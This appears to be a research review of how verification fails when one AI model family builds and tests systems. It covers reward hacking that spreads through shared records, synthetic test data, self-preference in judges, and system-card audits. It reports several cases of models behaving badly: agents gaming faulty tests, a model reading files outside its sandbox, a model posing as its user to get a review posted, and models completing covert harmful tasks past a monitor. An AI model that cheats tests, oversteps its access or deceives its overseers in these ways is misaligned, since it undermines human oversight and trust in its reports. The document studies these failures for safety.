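A project may run many copies of a model as agents that share files. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied whether reward hacking spreads between such agents. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each programming problem included a test with a wrong expected value, so a correct program could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the faulty test.

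Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of agents cheated when the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. All the agents had the same learned parameters, so the difference in cheating rates came from the record.

Vaid also had a copy of the model review the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so shared training did not stop it from recognising this kind of violation. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that later worked from that record also cheated. A good checker may not be enough to prevent cheating if the copies doing the development can still read the rejected work. Vaid did not test whether deleting that work would stop the cheating from spreading.

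Starting a new session removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Agents went on to a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated again if they had seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Training still affects how easily a model learns to cheat from its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid's problems were deliberately impossible to solve honestly. The agents that copied cheats were developers, and the study did not measure whether a tester becomes more lenient after reading accepted cheats. That would be worth checking in any project where developers and testers use the same files.

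### A fresh session with the same information

The models that Konstantinou and colleagues tested missed about 75% of the faults even in a fresh session, so seeing the code cannot explain those misses. The study never used a different model as the tester, so it cannot show how many of the misses come from shared training.

Haeri and Ghelichi looked more closely at what a fresh tester lacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 48 small programs from short requests that left out some of the rules. Thirty programs had bugs, none of them planted. Sonnet 4.6 then wrote tests without seeing any of the code:

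| What the tester received | Bugs caught out of 30 |
|---|---|
| The short request | 0 |
| The short request, with twice as many tests | 3 |
| The short request, with instructions to list the behaviours to test first | 2 |
| The short request, with instructions to test invalid inputs and edge cases | 18 |
| The full specification as a paragraph | 27 |
| The full specification as a checklist, with one test per rule | 30 |

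These results show that a developer and tester can overlook the same cases without sharing any code. Shared training may contribute, but so does working from the same incomplete requirements, which also affects human teams. For example, one program had to reject a range whose lower limit was above its upper limit, but the request did not mention this requirement.

The tester could write the necessary tests once someone supplied the rules. On the five core tasks that had bugs, removing the validation rules from the specification cut the number of bugs caught from 30 to 6. A model that worked out its own rules from the short request recovered only part of the benefit, because it mostly restated the request. For the same reason, a fresh session would probably not add snow to a domain description that omits it.

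### A different model as the tester

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, compared a tester from the builder's own model with one from another company. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small web-style services and wrote its own tests. Then a fresh copy of Sonnet 5.5, or GPT-5.5, wrote tests from the specification and added more after reading the code. The researchers scored each set of tests on 46 planted faults:

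| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The builder | 85.1% |
| A fresh copy of the same model | 95.4% |
| A model from another company | 85.1% |

The same-model tester did better than the other company's model on thirteen faults and worse on none. The experiment could not test for a shared blind spot, however, so this result does not establish that a fresh session is all a project needs. The builder's programs were all correct, so a copy of the model had no real mistakes to repeat. Two other language models and the researchers supplied the planted faults. In the probability models, a related tester could do very well on planted faults and badly on the faults its own family makes. Hamidi and colleagues also found that standard artificial faults are a poor substitute for the faults language models produce.

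The comparison has two other weaknesses. The fresh copy did extra work that the builder did not, including writing tests to catch deliberately broken versions of the program, so its advantage may not come only from the new session. Sonnet 5.5 may also be better than GPT-5.5 at this kind of testing. Ability clearly matters in Haeri and Ghelichi's results. When told to test edge cases, Sonnet 4.6 caught 11 of 15 bugs written by the smaller Haiku, 7 of 15 written by Sonnet 4.6 itself, and 2 of 11 written by the larger Opus.

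Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models judge real errors, and their results favour a different model. They studied 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to science questions. The checking model received only the problem and an answer, so there was no shared conversation. They measured the benefit of a checker as:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

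If a model answers 60% of questions correctly, and 75% of the answers a checker accepts are correct, the gain from checking is 15 percentage points. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from being checked by another model in the same family, and most from being checked by a model in a different family. Checkers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions resembled their own, even when the two models came from different families.

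This is the clearest evidence here for an effect of shared training, although similarity between solutions is only correlated with such training. The gain from self-checking may also have been low partly because the Qwen3 models already re-checked their work in 96% of their answers, which left fewer easy mistakes for a second check to find. The problems were mostly exam questions and puzzles, and the checkers only had to judge an answer, which is easier than deciding what to test.

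In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took AI-written programs that had passed the tests in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and submitted them to LeetCode, a programming site with its own test suites. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. LiveCodeBench uses a language model to help generate test inputs and a correct program to compute the expected outputs, so the missed errors suggest that the tests lacked the inputs needed to expose them.

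The AI-generated tests missed even more of the bugs in programs written by people. Language models' errors were less varied than human errors, and the tests were biased towards the kinds of error that models typically make. That bias could help when testing a component built by a language model. But models passed their own tests much more easily than official contest tests, which suggests that they leave out cases that are hard for them.

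Generating more tests in the same way has a limit. If each test has a probability p of revealing an error, and the tests' results have an average correlation of ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that the detection rate can never rise above about:

1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)

With p at 5% and ρ at 0.05, this limit is about 64%, however many tests the model writes.

### Separating context from training

Out of every 100 hard faults in small programs, the models found 14 with the code in the conversation and 25 without it, so it is fairly clear that shared context caused 11 of the misses. Shared training could explain at most the 75 faults missed without the code. It probably explains fewer, because some of those faults show up only on unusual inputs or come from an unclear description, and a tester with different training would miss some of these too.

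Lu and colleagues show that shared training makes models worse at judging answers, but none of these experiments measures how much additional harm it does when a model has to design tests. A direct measurement would need four groups, with the developing model and a different model each testing with and without seeing the code, on faults the developing model really made. The two models would also have to be about equally good at finding other developers' faults. Detecting an improvement from 25% to 36%, as large as the effect of hiding the code, would take roughly 270 faults per group if each group had different faults.

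## Experiments in which generated data both trains and tests a model

In the programming experiments, a tester that misread the task wrote wrong expected values. When an image generator supplies both the training and test data for a component, the test images and their labels, which serve as the expected values, can repeat a mistake from the training data. Researchers have measured this by training a model on generated data, then scoring it on new data from the same generator and on real data.

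### Three ways generated data can mislead a verifier

Besides missing cases and repeated label errors, generated images can mislead a verifier through artefacts. Each of the three problems leaves a sign that a developer can measure with some real photographs or human labels:

- Missing cases: coverage is low, meaning that many real photographs have no similar image in the generated set.
- Repeated label errors: if people relabel a random sample of the generated test images, their labels will differ from the generator's.
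- Artefacts: generated images carry traces of how the generator made them, such as textures that are too smooth, and the component learns to rely on those traces. Its score then drops on photographs that show the same things.

Suppose a developer tests the stop-sign detector in four ways:

| Test images | Labels from | Signs found |
|---|---|---|
| New images from the generator | The generator | 98% |
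| The same images | People | 95% |
| Photographs of the same kinds of scene | People | 90% |
| Random photographs from the road | People | 84% |

Label errors account for the first three points of the drop, artefacts for roughly the next five and missing cases for roughly the last six. The split is approximate because photographs of "the same kinds of scene" will also differ from the generated images in ways unrelated to artefacts. A developer with only the first row would miss the 14-point drop and conclude that the detector meets its 95% requirement.

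### Scores on generated and real images

Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, compared the first and last of these scores for 13 text-to-image generators released between 2022 and 2025. They chose 200 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and had each generator make 500 images per category from the category's name. They trained a standard image classifier on each generator's images, then tested it on new images from that generator and on 10,000 real photographs. A classifier trained on real photographs classified 73.0% of the real test photographs correctly. The table shows six of the 13 generators.

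| Generator | Year | Accuracy on its own images | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2022 | 79.6% | 45.5% |
| SDXL-Turbo | 2023 | 99.2% | 10.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | 2024 | 92.6% | 39.4% |
| Flux-dev | 2024 | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| Lumina 2.0 | 2025 | 93.3% | 24.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | 97.9% | 9.9% |

All 13 classifiers scored higher on generated images, by 21 to 89 points. Across the 13 generators, the two scores correlate at about −0.45. That could be chance with so few generators, but a developer who picked the generator with the highest score on its own images would have got one of the worst classifiers.

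The gap was also large for object detection, which is closer to the stop-sign task. A detector trained on Qwen-Image's output had an average precision of 69.5 out of 100 on generated images and 3.1 on photographs. A detector trained on photographs scored 20.2 on photographs. Another model, SAM3, drew the boxes on all the images, including the real test photographs. If SAM3 consistently misses some kind of object, none of these scores would show it.

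Much of the gap arose because the generated sets were too narrow and left out cases. Classifiers trained on photographs recognised the generated images fairly well, so most images looked like what they were supposed to show. But newer generators tended to put one object in the centre, in front of a plain or blurred background. When Adamkiewicz and colleagues replaced the category names with detailed captions of real photographs, both coverage and accuracy on photographs rose. This remedy requires real photographs, which a fully generated project lacks, and it would add snow-covered signs only if someone had photographed one.

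Adamkiewicz and colleagues also isolated the artefacts caused by compression. Many generators work on a compressed version of an image and expand it at the end. The researchers compressed and expanded real photographs with the software of three generators, trained classifiers on the results and tested them on untouched photographs. The content and labels stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy came from the processing. Accuracy fell from 73.0% to around 70%. With only fine detail available, it fell from 51.6% to around 37%. Compression explains only two or three points of the overall gap, although other steps in generation may also leave artefacts.

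*The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024) reports that models learned significantly more from photographs retrieved from a generator's own training data than from images the generator made. It attributes this partly to artefacts in the generated images and to semantic errors, in which an image does not match its description and so has the wrong label.

Some of the gap between generated and real scores can come from ordinary differences between data sets. In *How far generated data can impact Neural Networks performance?* (2023), a facial-expression classifier trained on generated faces scored 97.6% on generated faces and 47% on a collection of real ones. A classifier trained on real faces scored nearly the same on that real collection. A developer needs a comparison score, like the 73.0% from the ImageNet experiment, to tell how much of a drop is due to generated data.

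### Changing the generator between training and testing

If a classifier exploits the quirks of one generator, testing it on another generator's data should reveal that. In *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (2023), van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar tried this with tabular data, such as medical records. They trained up to 20 generators on the same real records, each from a different random start. They then trained a prediction model on one generator's output and tested it on new output from that generator, on output from the others, and on held-out real records.

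| Data | Same generator | Other generators | Real records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles (artificial data) | 0.819 | 0.506 | 0.508 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.877 | 0.769 | 0.711 |
| Covid-19 | 0.832 | 0.815 | 0.912 |
| Average of five data sets | 0.841 | 0.724 | 0.738 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on the Circles data, so the model had learned almost nothing about the real pattern, yet it scored 0.819 on the same-generator test. On the Covid-19 data, both generated tests underestimated the model's performance, so changing the generator does not guarantee an accurate estimate.

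The choice of test generator also affected which model looked best. On real prostate cancer records, logistic regression, a simple method, ranked first of seven models. It ranked fourth when the training and test data came from the same generator, behind more complex models that could copy that generator's errors. With data from the other generators, all seven models ranked in the same order as on real records.

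These generators had the same design and the same source records, so they probably shared any gap in those records. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of removing errors peculiar to one generator. It does not measure the further benefit of using a generator with different training data, which a project would need if its whole model family had never learned about snow-covered signs. A second batch from the same image generator would not provide even the benefit measured here.

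### Limits on what a generated score can prove

Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk (2026), in *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, worked out when success on generated data guarantees success on real data. They assume that the labels follow the same rule in both. In the simplest case, no kind of input is more than C times as common in reality as in the generator's output. Then:

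real error rate ≤ C × error rate on generated data

If C is 5 and the component fails on 0.2% of generated cases, it fails on at most 1% of real ones. But if the generator never produces snow-covered signs, no finite C exists and the guarantee is lost. Odunlami and colleagues prove that no amount of generated data can then distinguish a good classifier from one that gets all the missing cases wrong, as long as the type of model is flexible enough to treat those cases differently. This holds even when the generated images are, on average, extremely close to real ones, so a small measured distance between the two data sets does not guarantee coverage.

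A weaker guarantee holds if the component cannot change its answer abruptly between similar images. Its extra error on real data is at most the probability that a real image lies too far from every generated image the component gets right. A developer would have to estimate that probability from real images.

To check whether such a bad classifier could exist in practice, Odunlami and colleagues had four recent generators recreate ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears from captions, for a total of 32,200 images. They trained classifiers on correctly labelled generated images and deliberately mislabelled photographs. One classifier misclassified about 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of photographs. Normal training would almost certainly never produce this classifier, but no test on generated images would reject it.

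Another network learned to tell the generated images from the photographs almost perfectly, although many of the generated images look photorealistic. This is a problem for the discriminator method that EASA mentions for checking representativeness, because a strong discriminator would reject nearly every generated data set, including those whose differences from real data don't affect the component.

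Results were more encouraging with normal training. Odunlami and colleagues trained 90 network designs on generated images alone. Designs that did better on generated test images also tended to do better on photographs, and the generated score explained up to 92% of the variation in real error (r² of up to 0.92). This is consistent with the negative correlation in the ImageNet experiment, because that experiment compared different generators. A developer who has chosen a generator can use its test images to help choose between candidate models. The developer still needs photographs to measure the real error, because every design could do 30 points worse on photographs without weakening the correlation.

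### Benchmarks written by language models

In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether a text-based test favours the model that wrote it. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts in each of several less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three translated the texts into English, and the model that had written a text scored its translations. On average over four languages, each model ranked its own translations first.

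The researchers then scored the translations with an unrelated program, which removed the judging bias of the model that wrote the test texts but still used its texts. The table shows how many places higher each model ranked on its own test than on the other models' tests.

| Model | Wrote the texts and judged | Wrote the texts only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
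| Claude Opus 4 | 0.55 | 0.09 |

Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from writing the test, while most of Claude Opus 4's came from judging. A project that replaces only the judge may therefore keep much of the bias.

One reason is that models write tests they can pass. When Gemini had to supply a correct translation along with each Bemba text, it wrote texts that it could translate better, and its error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The change was much smaller for the other two models. The stop-sign detector raises a similar concern, because a model that must also label its images may avoid scenes it cannot label.

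The instructions asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts were still more similar to each other than to the other models' texts. About 22% of Gemini's texts repeated the same phrases many times, and each model translated its own repetitive texts better than the other models did. Selecting more varied texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. Xu and colleagues chose these languages partly because models score almost perfectly in widely used ones, which makes any bias hard to measure. The effect may be smaller where a model has plenty of training data, but an image generator probably hasn't been trained on many images of snow-covered signs.

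*Silencer* (2025) compares generated benchmarks with human-annotated ones in mathematics and general knowledge, and reports that some models did worse on the generated versions than the human benchmarks would suggest. Because the bias in model-written tests does not always raise scores, a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting a standard amount.

### Preference leakage

In the translation experiment, the models judged their own work. A verifying model would usually judge a component that learned from a related model's data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this arrangement in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts, and smaller "student" models learned from each set of answers. The three large models then compared the students' answers to new questions.

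Let W₁ be how often a student wins when its own teacher judges, and W₂ how often it wins when the rival student's teacher judges. Its leakage is:

(W₁ − average of W₁ and W₂) / average of W₁ and W₂

The preference leakage score is the mean of this figure for the two students. If each student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other student's teacher judges, the score is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 20%.

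| Relation between the data's author and the judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers, same prompts reused | 19.3% |
| Author trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same company, same series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example) | 2.8% |

The bias shrinks as the relation becomes more distant, but the last row may exaggerate this trend because GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weaker judge, and a judge that chose winners at random would score zero. Leakage also varied between pairs of models and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, even though each judged its own students as well as the other's.

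The bias seems to come partly from style. A simple classifier was 82.4% accurate at identifying which of three teachers a student had learned from, whereas the judges were mostly no better than chance at recognising their own students. Rewriting answers to remove their style lowered the bias score for the GPT and Gemini pair from 17.5% to 9.0%. Telling a judge to be fair may therefore not help much, since it cannot tell which answers it is favouring. In a separate test, extra instructions had no benefit, but adjusting the judge's scores using a set of held-out examples reduced a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

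Leakage was lowest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. A model that only decides whether a box surrounds a stop sign has little opportunity to favour a style. The risk is greater when a model grades written work, such as the justification that a domain description is complete.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can also pass on traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

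1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
2. They threw out any answer that contained anything except numbers and separators.
3. They trained a "student" copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without telling it about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. They did not find it when the teacher and student had different base models. This suggests that only a model with nearly the same parameters as the teacher picks up the signal in the numbers.

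Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. It depended on LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The effect was strongest with medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when the researchers retrained the whole model. It also depended on context. Before training, one student named wolves in 8.9% of answers. After training, it named them in 50.4% when the test used the same opening instructions as its training, and in 12.9% when the test had none. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect. However, Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results with OpenAI's commercial training service. Its methods are not public, so these limits may not apply there.

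Subliminal learning is a minor concern for the stop-sign detector, because a small image network does not share a base model with the language model that built it. The risk is greater for a verifying model that a company has trained on the developing model's labels or notes, if both started from the same base. Checking those notes for errors would not rule the problem out. But the models in these experiments passed on preferences for things like animals, and nobody has shown that a model would pass on a tendency to overlook snow-covered signs in the same way.

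### The case for generated tests

Generated tests can supply cases that real data lacks. If a condition appears in one frame out of 100,000, a developer needs about 30 million frames to collect 300 examples, and some situations are too dangerous to stage. A generator can produce 300 examples in an afternoon and vary the light, distance and amount of snow one at a time, so the developer can find the point at which the detector starts to fail.

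Some generated data also comes with correct labels, but this is a stronger argument for using simulators than for using image generators. A conventional simulator that places a three-dimensional sign in a scene can calculate the sign's exact bounding box, even when snow covers it. A text-to-image generator usually provides only the picture and the prompt, so Adamkiewicz and colleagues needed SAM3 to draw the boxes.

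Generated data can improve estimates of a model's performance on small groups of cases. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) describes a method that trains several generators on the available test data and uses their output to estimate performance on rare subgroups and under changed conditions. Differences between the generators give an uncertainty range, which reliably contained the true performance in the experiments. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) gives a theoretical analysis for cases where the real test set is small and nobody can extend it.

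In both methods, the generator learns from real test data and supplements it, but the one-family project has no real test data. These results are good evidence that generated data can extend a real test set, but not that it can replace one.

### Completeness and representativeness in the MLEAP project

If a developer could prove that a data set was complete and representative, its origin would matter less. EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP (Machine Learning Application Approval), partly to find methods of proving this. The French testing laboratory LNE and two companies, Airbus Protect and Numalis, carried it out. *MLEAP Final Report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, May 2024) identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, and drew on more than 80 publications and tools. The team tested the most promising methods on small practice data sets,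 then on larger ones, and finally on aviation tasks. The tasks were transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

The methods gave useful information about image and tabular data but not about speech data. None could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors. Galibert and colleagues describe the results as "fuzzy" and conclude that experts must still analyse them carefully. In slides for a conference that July, EASA (2024) noted a lack of tools designed for these two properties.

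MLEAP recommends starting from the operational design domain to decide what data to collect, and from the trained model's behaviour to find where the data needs improving. In a one-family project, both starting points depend on the generating model.

The same slides mention a tension between representativeness and diversity. A representative data set can be used to estimate the overall failure rate, but it contains few snow-covered signs because they are rare, so it offers few chances to find this fault. A diverse set contains many, which makes the fault easier to find but the overall failure rate harder to estimate. A generator can supply the diverse set, while the representative one needs real data to establish how common each condition is.

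### When a generated test set can be trusted

A generated test set is most trustworthy when the generator defines the right answer, as in EASA's exception for surrogate models. In MLEAP's collision-avoidance task, for example, the network has to reproduce a set of lookup tables, so outputs taken from those tables are correct by definition.

For other components, such as the stop-sign detector, a developer can learn more from a failure on a generated test than from a pass. If a person confirms that a generated image of a half-covered sign shows something that could occur on the road and is correctly labelled, the detector's failure to find the sign is evidence of a fault, whatever else the generator leaves out. The detector might pass on the same image because of an artefact that a camera would not produce.

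A developer can use generated tests to compare candidate models after showing, on a few models tested on both generated and real data, that the two scores rise and fall together. Those few should include models about as good as the final one. The 90 designs that Odunlami and colleagues trained varied widely, and scores that correlate well across a wide range of models can still correlate poorly among the best ones.

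To claim a failure rate for a particular condition, the developer also needs real examples of that condition, though perhaps not many. With 100 independently labelled photographs of snow-covered signs and a detection rate near 90%, the margin of error is about plus or minus six percentage points. That is too wide to confirm a 95% requirement, but narrow enough to detect a gap of 21 points, the smallest in the ImageNet experiment. If the scores on photographs and generated images of the same condition agree within that margin, the developer can reasonably use the generated images to study finer variations, such as different amounts of snow. The developer could not assume the same agreement for conditions that nobody has photographed.

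## How AI models already build and test machine-learning systems

AI laboratories already use their models for much of the work that the experiments imitate. Most of the public evidence comes from system cards, the reports that laboratories publish with new models describing how they trained and tested them. Outsiders therefore mainly learn what the laboratories choose to disclose. The cards cover language models rather than components such as a stop-sign detector, but they show what happens when the builder and tester belong to one model family.

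### Models that worked on their own training and tests

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to its own models. By June 2026, Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, according to a company figure reported by Fortune (2026). That figure does not separate code that trains models from code that tests them.

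In February 2026, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to be "instrumental in creating itself" (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*). Early versions helped to debug the training run, manage the model's deployment and diagnose test results.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a researcher wanted to know how much more work GPT-5.3-Codex did per turn. The model itself designed simple text searches to count clarifying questions, positive and negative replies from users, and signs of progress. It ran them over all the session logs and wrote a report with its conclusions. OpenAI reported that users were happier because the model understood them better and asked fewer questions.

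The same model therefore did the work, chose the measure and interpreted the result. A drop in clarifying questions could mean the model had started to guess when it should have asked. A person can spot that problem by reading a simple text search more easily than by examining a judgement made inside a neural network. OpenAI describes no separate check of the analysis and does not discuss how using a model to diagnose its own evaluations might affect them.

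Anthropic discussed this risk in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Its staff used the model extensively to debug the software that evaluated it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could influence the software that measures it. Teams in a hurry might also accept code changes they do not fully understand.

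Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, because its training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous goals and it had found no evidence of any. This argument is partly circular if that finding relied in part on evaluation software that Opus 4.6 had helped to debug. It also addresses only deliberate interference, but a model with no bad intentions can still misread what an evaluation is supposed to measure and change it to match that misreading.

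Anthropic's specialist teams wrote a report on the model's capabilities, a separate internal team criticised it, and two executives made the final decision. These reviewers could challenge the report's reasoning, but if a fault in the evaluation code had distorted the scores, they would have relied on the wrong scores too.

### Claude models as auditors of Claude

By September 2026, Claude models had several roles in testing their successors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with the same parameters but different safeguards. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself. The table shows some of the tasks it used related models for, and what came from other sources.

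| Job | Model that did it | Input from people or other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Probing the new model in simulated situations | Mythos 5 and a version of it without safety training | People wrote most of the 2,100 or so scenario descriptions |
| Scoring its behaviour in them | Mythos 5 | Experts read hundreds of transcripts across the whole assessment |
| Looking for cheating during training | Opus 4.8 | Staff also reviewed some of the training by hand |
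| Watching for hidden harmful tasks on a Linux computer | Opus 4.8 | Redwood Research and EquiStamp developed the original test |
| Reviewing the draft of the alignment assessment | Mythos 5 | The model could read staff discussions |

The first two jobs formed an automated audit with about 4,100 sessions per model. Anthropic listed the audit's likely blind spots, including long tasks, work with other AI agents, languages other than English, and tasks that are impossible without breaking the rules. The investigating model also played any other agents in a scenario, so their behaviour may not have been realistic. People wrote most of the scenarios, which gave the audit some cases from outside the model family, but Mythos 5 still decided how each scenario unfolded and whether the result was acceptable.

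Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5.1 favours its own model family when acting as a judge. The model graded transcripts of unacceptable behaviour and was told that either Claude or another company's model had produced them. It was more lenient towards Claude by about 0.1 points out of 10, which suggests that the name alone causes little favouritism. But the transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the test could not reveal mistakes that the judge overlooks regardless of which model it thinks made them. In the preference-leakage experiments, judges favoured related models even though they could not recognise them.

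The Linux test comes closer to measuring what a related checker misses. The tested model had to do an ordinary job while secretly doing something harmful, such as copying a password, and Opus 4.8 read everything it wrote. Mythos 5.1 completed the harmful task undetected in about 13% of attempts when it could reason at length first, and in about 22% when it could not. Anthropic had searched for instructions that made the models as stealthy as possible, so these rates do not apply to normal use. Because Opus 4.8 was the only monitor, the results do not show whether another company's model would have caught more.

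A related reviewer can still be useful if it has good evidence. Mythos 5 compared the draft assessment with internal discussions and judged it accurate, but noted that the draft mentioned two other worrying observations only in aggregate and left out some audit gaps that staff had identified. Anthropic published these criticisms and broadly agreed with the review. Mythos 5 could find the omissions because staff had written about them elsewhere. The exercise did not test whether it would detect a problem that nobody at Anthropic had raised.

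In CoBench, another of Anthropic's tests, a model receives the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. A model also grades the answer against the cause the engineers identified. The grader may misjudge a comparison, but it doesn't decide what the right answer is. The stop-sign project could build a similar test from faults that engineers had already traced in an earlier detector.

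A model tested in a simulated audit may pick up signs that the situation isn't real, much as artefacts can reveal that an image was generated. In one long simulated conversation, Mythos 5.1 supported a lonely user well, and neither side mentioned a test. But when Anthropic used another model to translate Mythos 5.1's internal activity into words, the output included phrases about a synthetic conversation under evaluation.

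Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, seems to react more often to signs that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. A judge model produced these scores, so they are estimates. cheema mainly criticizes Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A language model that verifies the stop-sign detector might reason about being tested, although the detector itself, a small image network, would not.

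### Faults that related checkers missed

Anthropic's most detailed example of a failed check involves its training environments, simulated computers where a model practises tasks and earns rewards. Some environments showed a login screen but provided no password, which rewarded the model for guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, creating new access keys.

Staff noticed the problem while reading training records early in the run for Mythos 5.1. They then built a separate test with new simulated computers, and every Claude model they tried looked for login details in every attempt. A full audit found that around half of the environments for this kind of computer use either rewarded cheating or left an easy way to cheat. Anthropic removed those environments from future runs until it could improve them.

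Anthropic had tested new environments for such flaws before using them, but with older, weaker models that could not find some of the tricks. It also had not rechecked older environments after improving its method. The checkers came from the same family, but they seem to have missed the tricks through lack of ability or effort rather than a shared misconception. Anthropic found that weaker models discover more of these tricks when given much more computing time and better instructions. Some of their misses therefore vary between attempts, so repeated checking helps, but someone still had to notice that the first round of checks had failed.

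Outside testers caught other problems. One partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, with access to a compiler outside it. In one of thousands of trials, the model used the compiler to read files it should not have been able to reach. The partner searched its earlier records and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity because the model had not hidden its actions or changed anything outside the test. The flaw was in the partner's sandbox, so Anthropic's own tests were very unlikely to expose it.

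Outside testers can also introduce shared errors. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in cybersecurity tests built by one partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet. In another case, the security company Gray Swan found that some of its published results were wrong. It had labelled certain runs "without thinking", but Anthropic's interface had started turning on extended reasoning by default. Gray Swan's staff and tests were separate from Anthropic's, but this change still affected its results.

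Even a record of human review may be unreliable if a model can write it. In one internal session, a user told Fable 5.1 to post a code review. A second copy of the model, working under the first, refused because it had no direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another copy with a message in which it posed as the user and claimed to have written the review personally. In fact, the user had only said "post". An automatic safeguard blocked the command.

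Anthropic found behaviour of this kind in fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses. But one such case could matter a lot in an AMLAS log of who verified what. If the post had gone through, the log would have shown a human review that never happened. A developer can guard against this by having reviewers sign their work through an account that no model can use.

### What outside evaluators could see

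METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Mythos 5.1 before its release. It had access for ten business days and ran three evaluations of its own, but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR suspected that the model could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic described this as consistent with its own assessment, but METR had said it was not verifying whether the model crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds.

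In this arrangement, Anthropic and METR have separate people but rely largely on the same evidence. If an error in Anthropic's evaluation software had changed the benchmark scores, METR would have received the wrong scores, and only its three evaluations could have revealed the error. A certification assessor who reads a developer's test reports without running any tests relies on the developer's results in the same way.

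METR later had much more access. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal performance data, computing use and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, but it still lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance.

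Anthropic had been more reserved. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, concludes that the company's internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of its pace due to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's threshold for an early warning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went further in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), disputing Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research.

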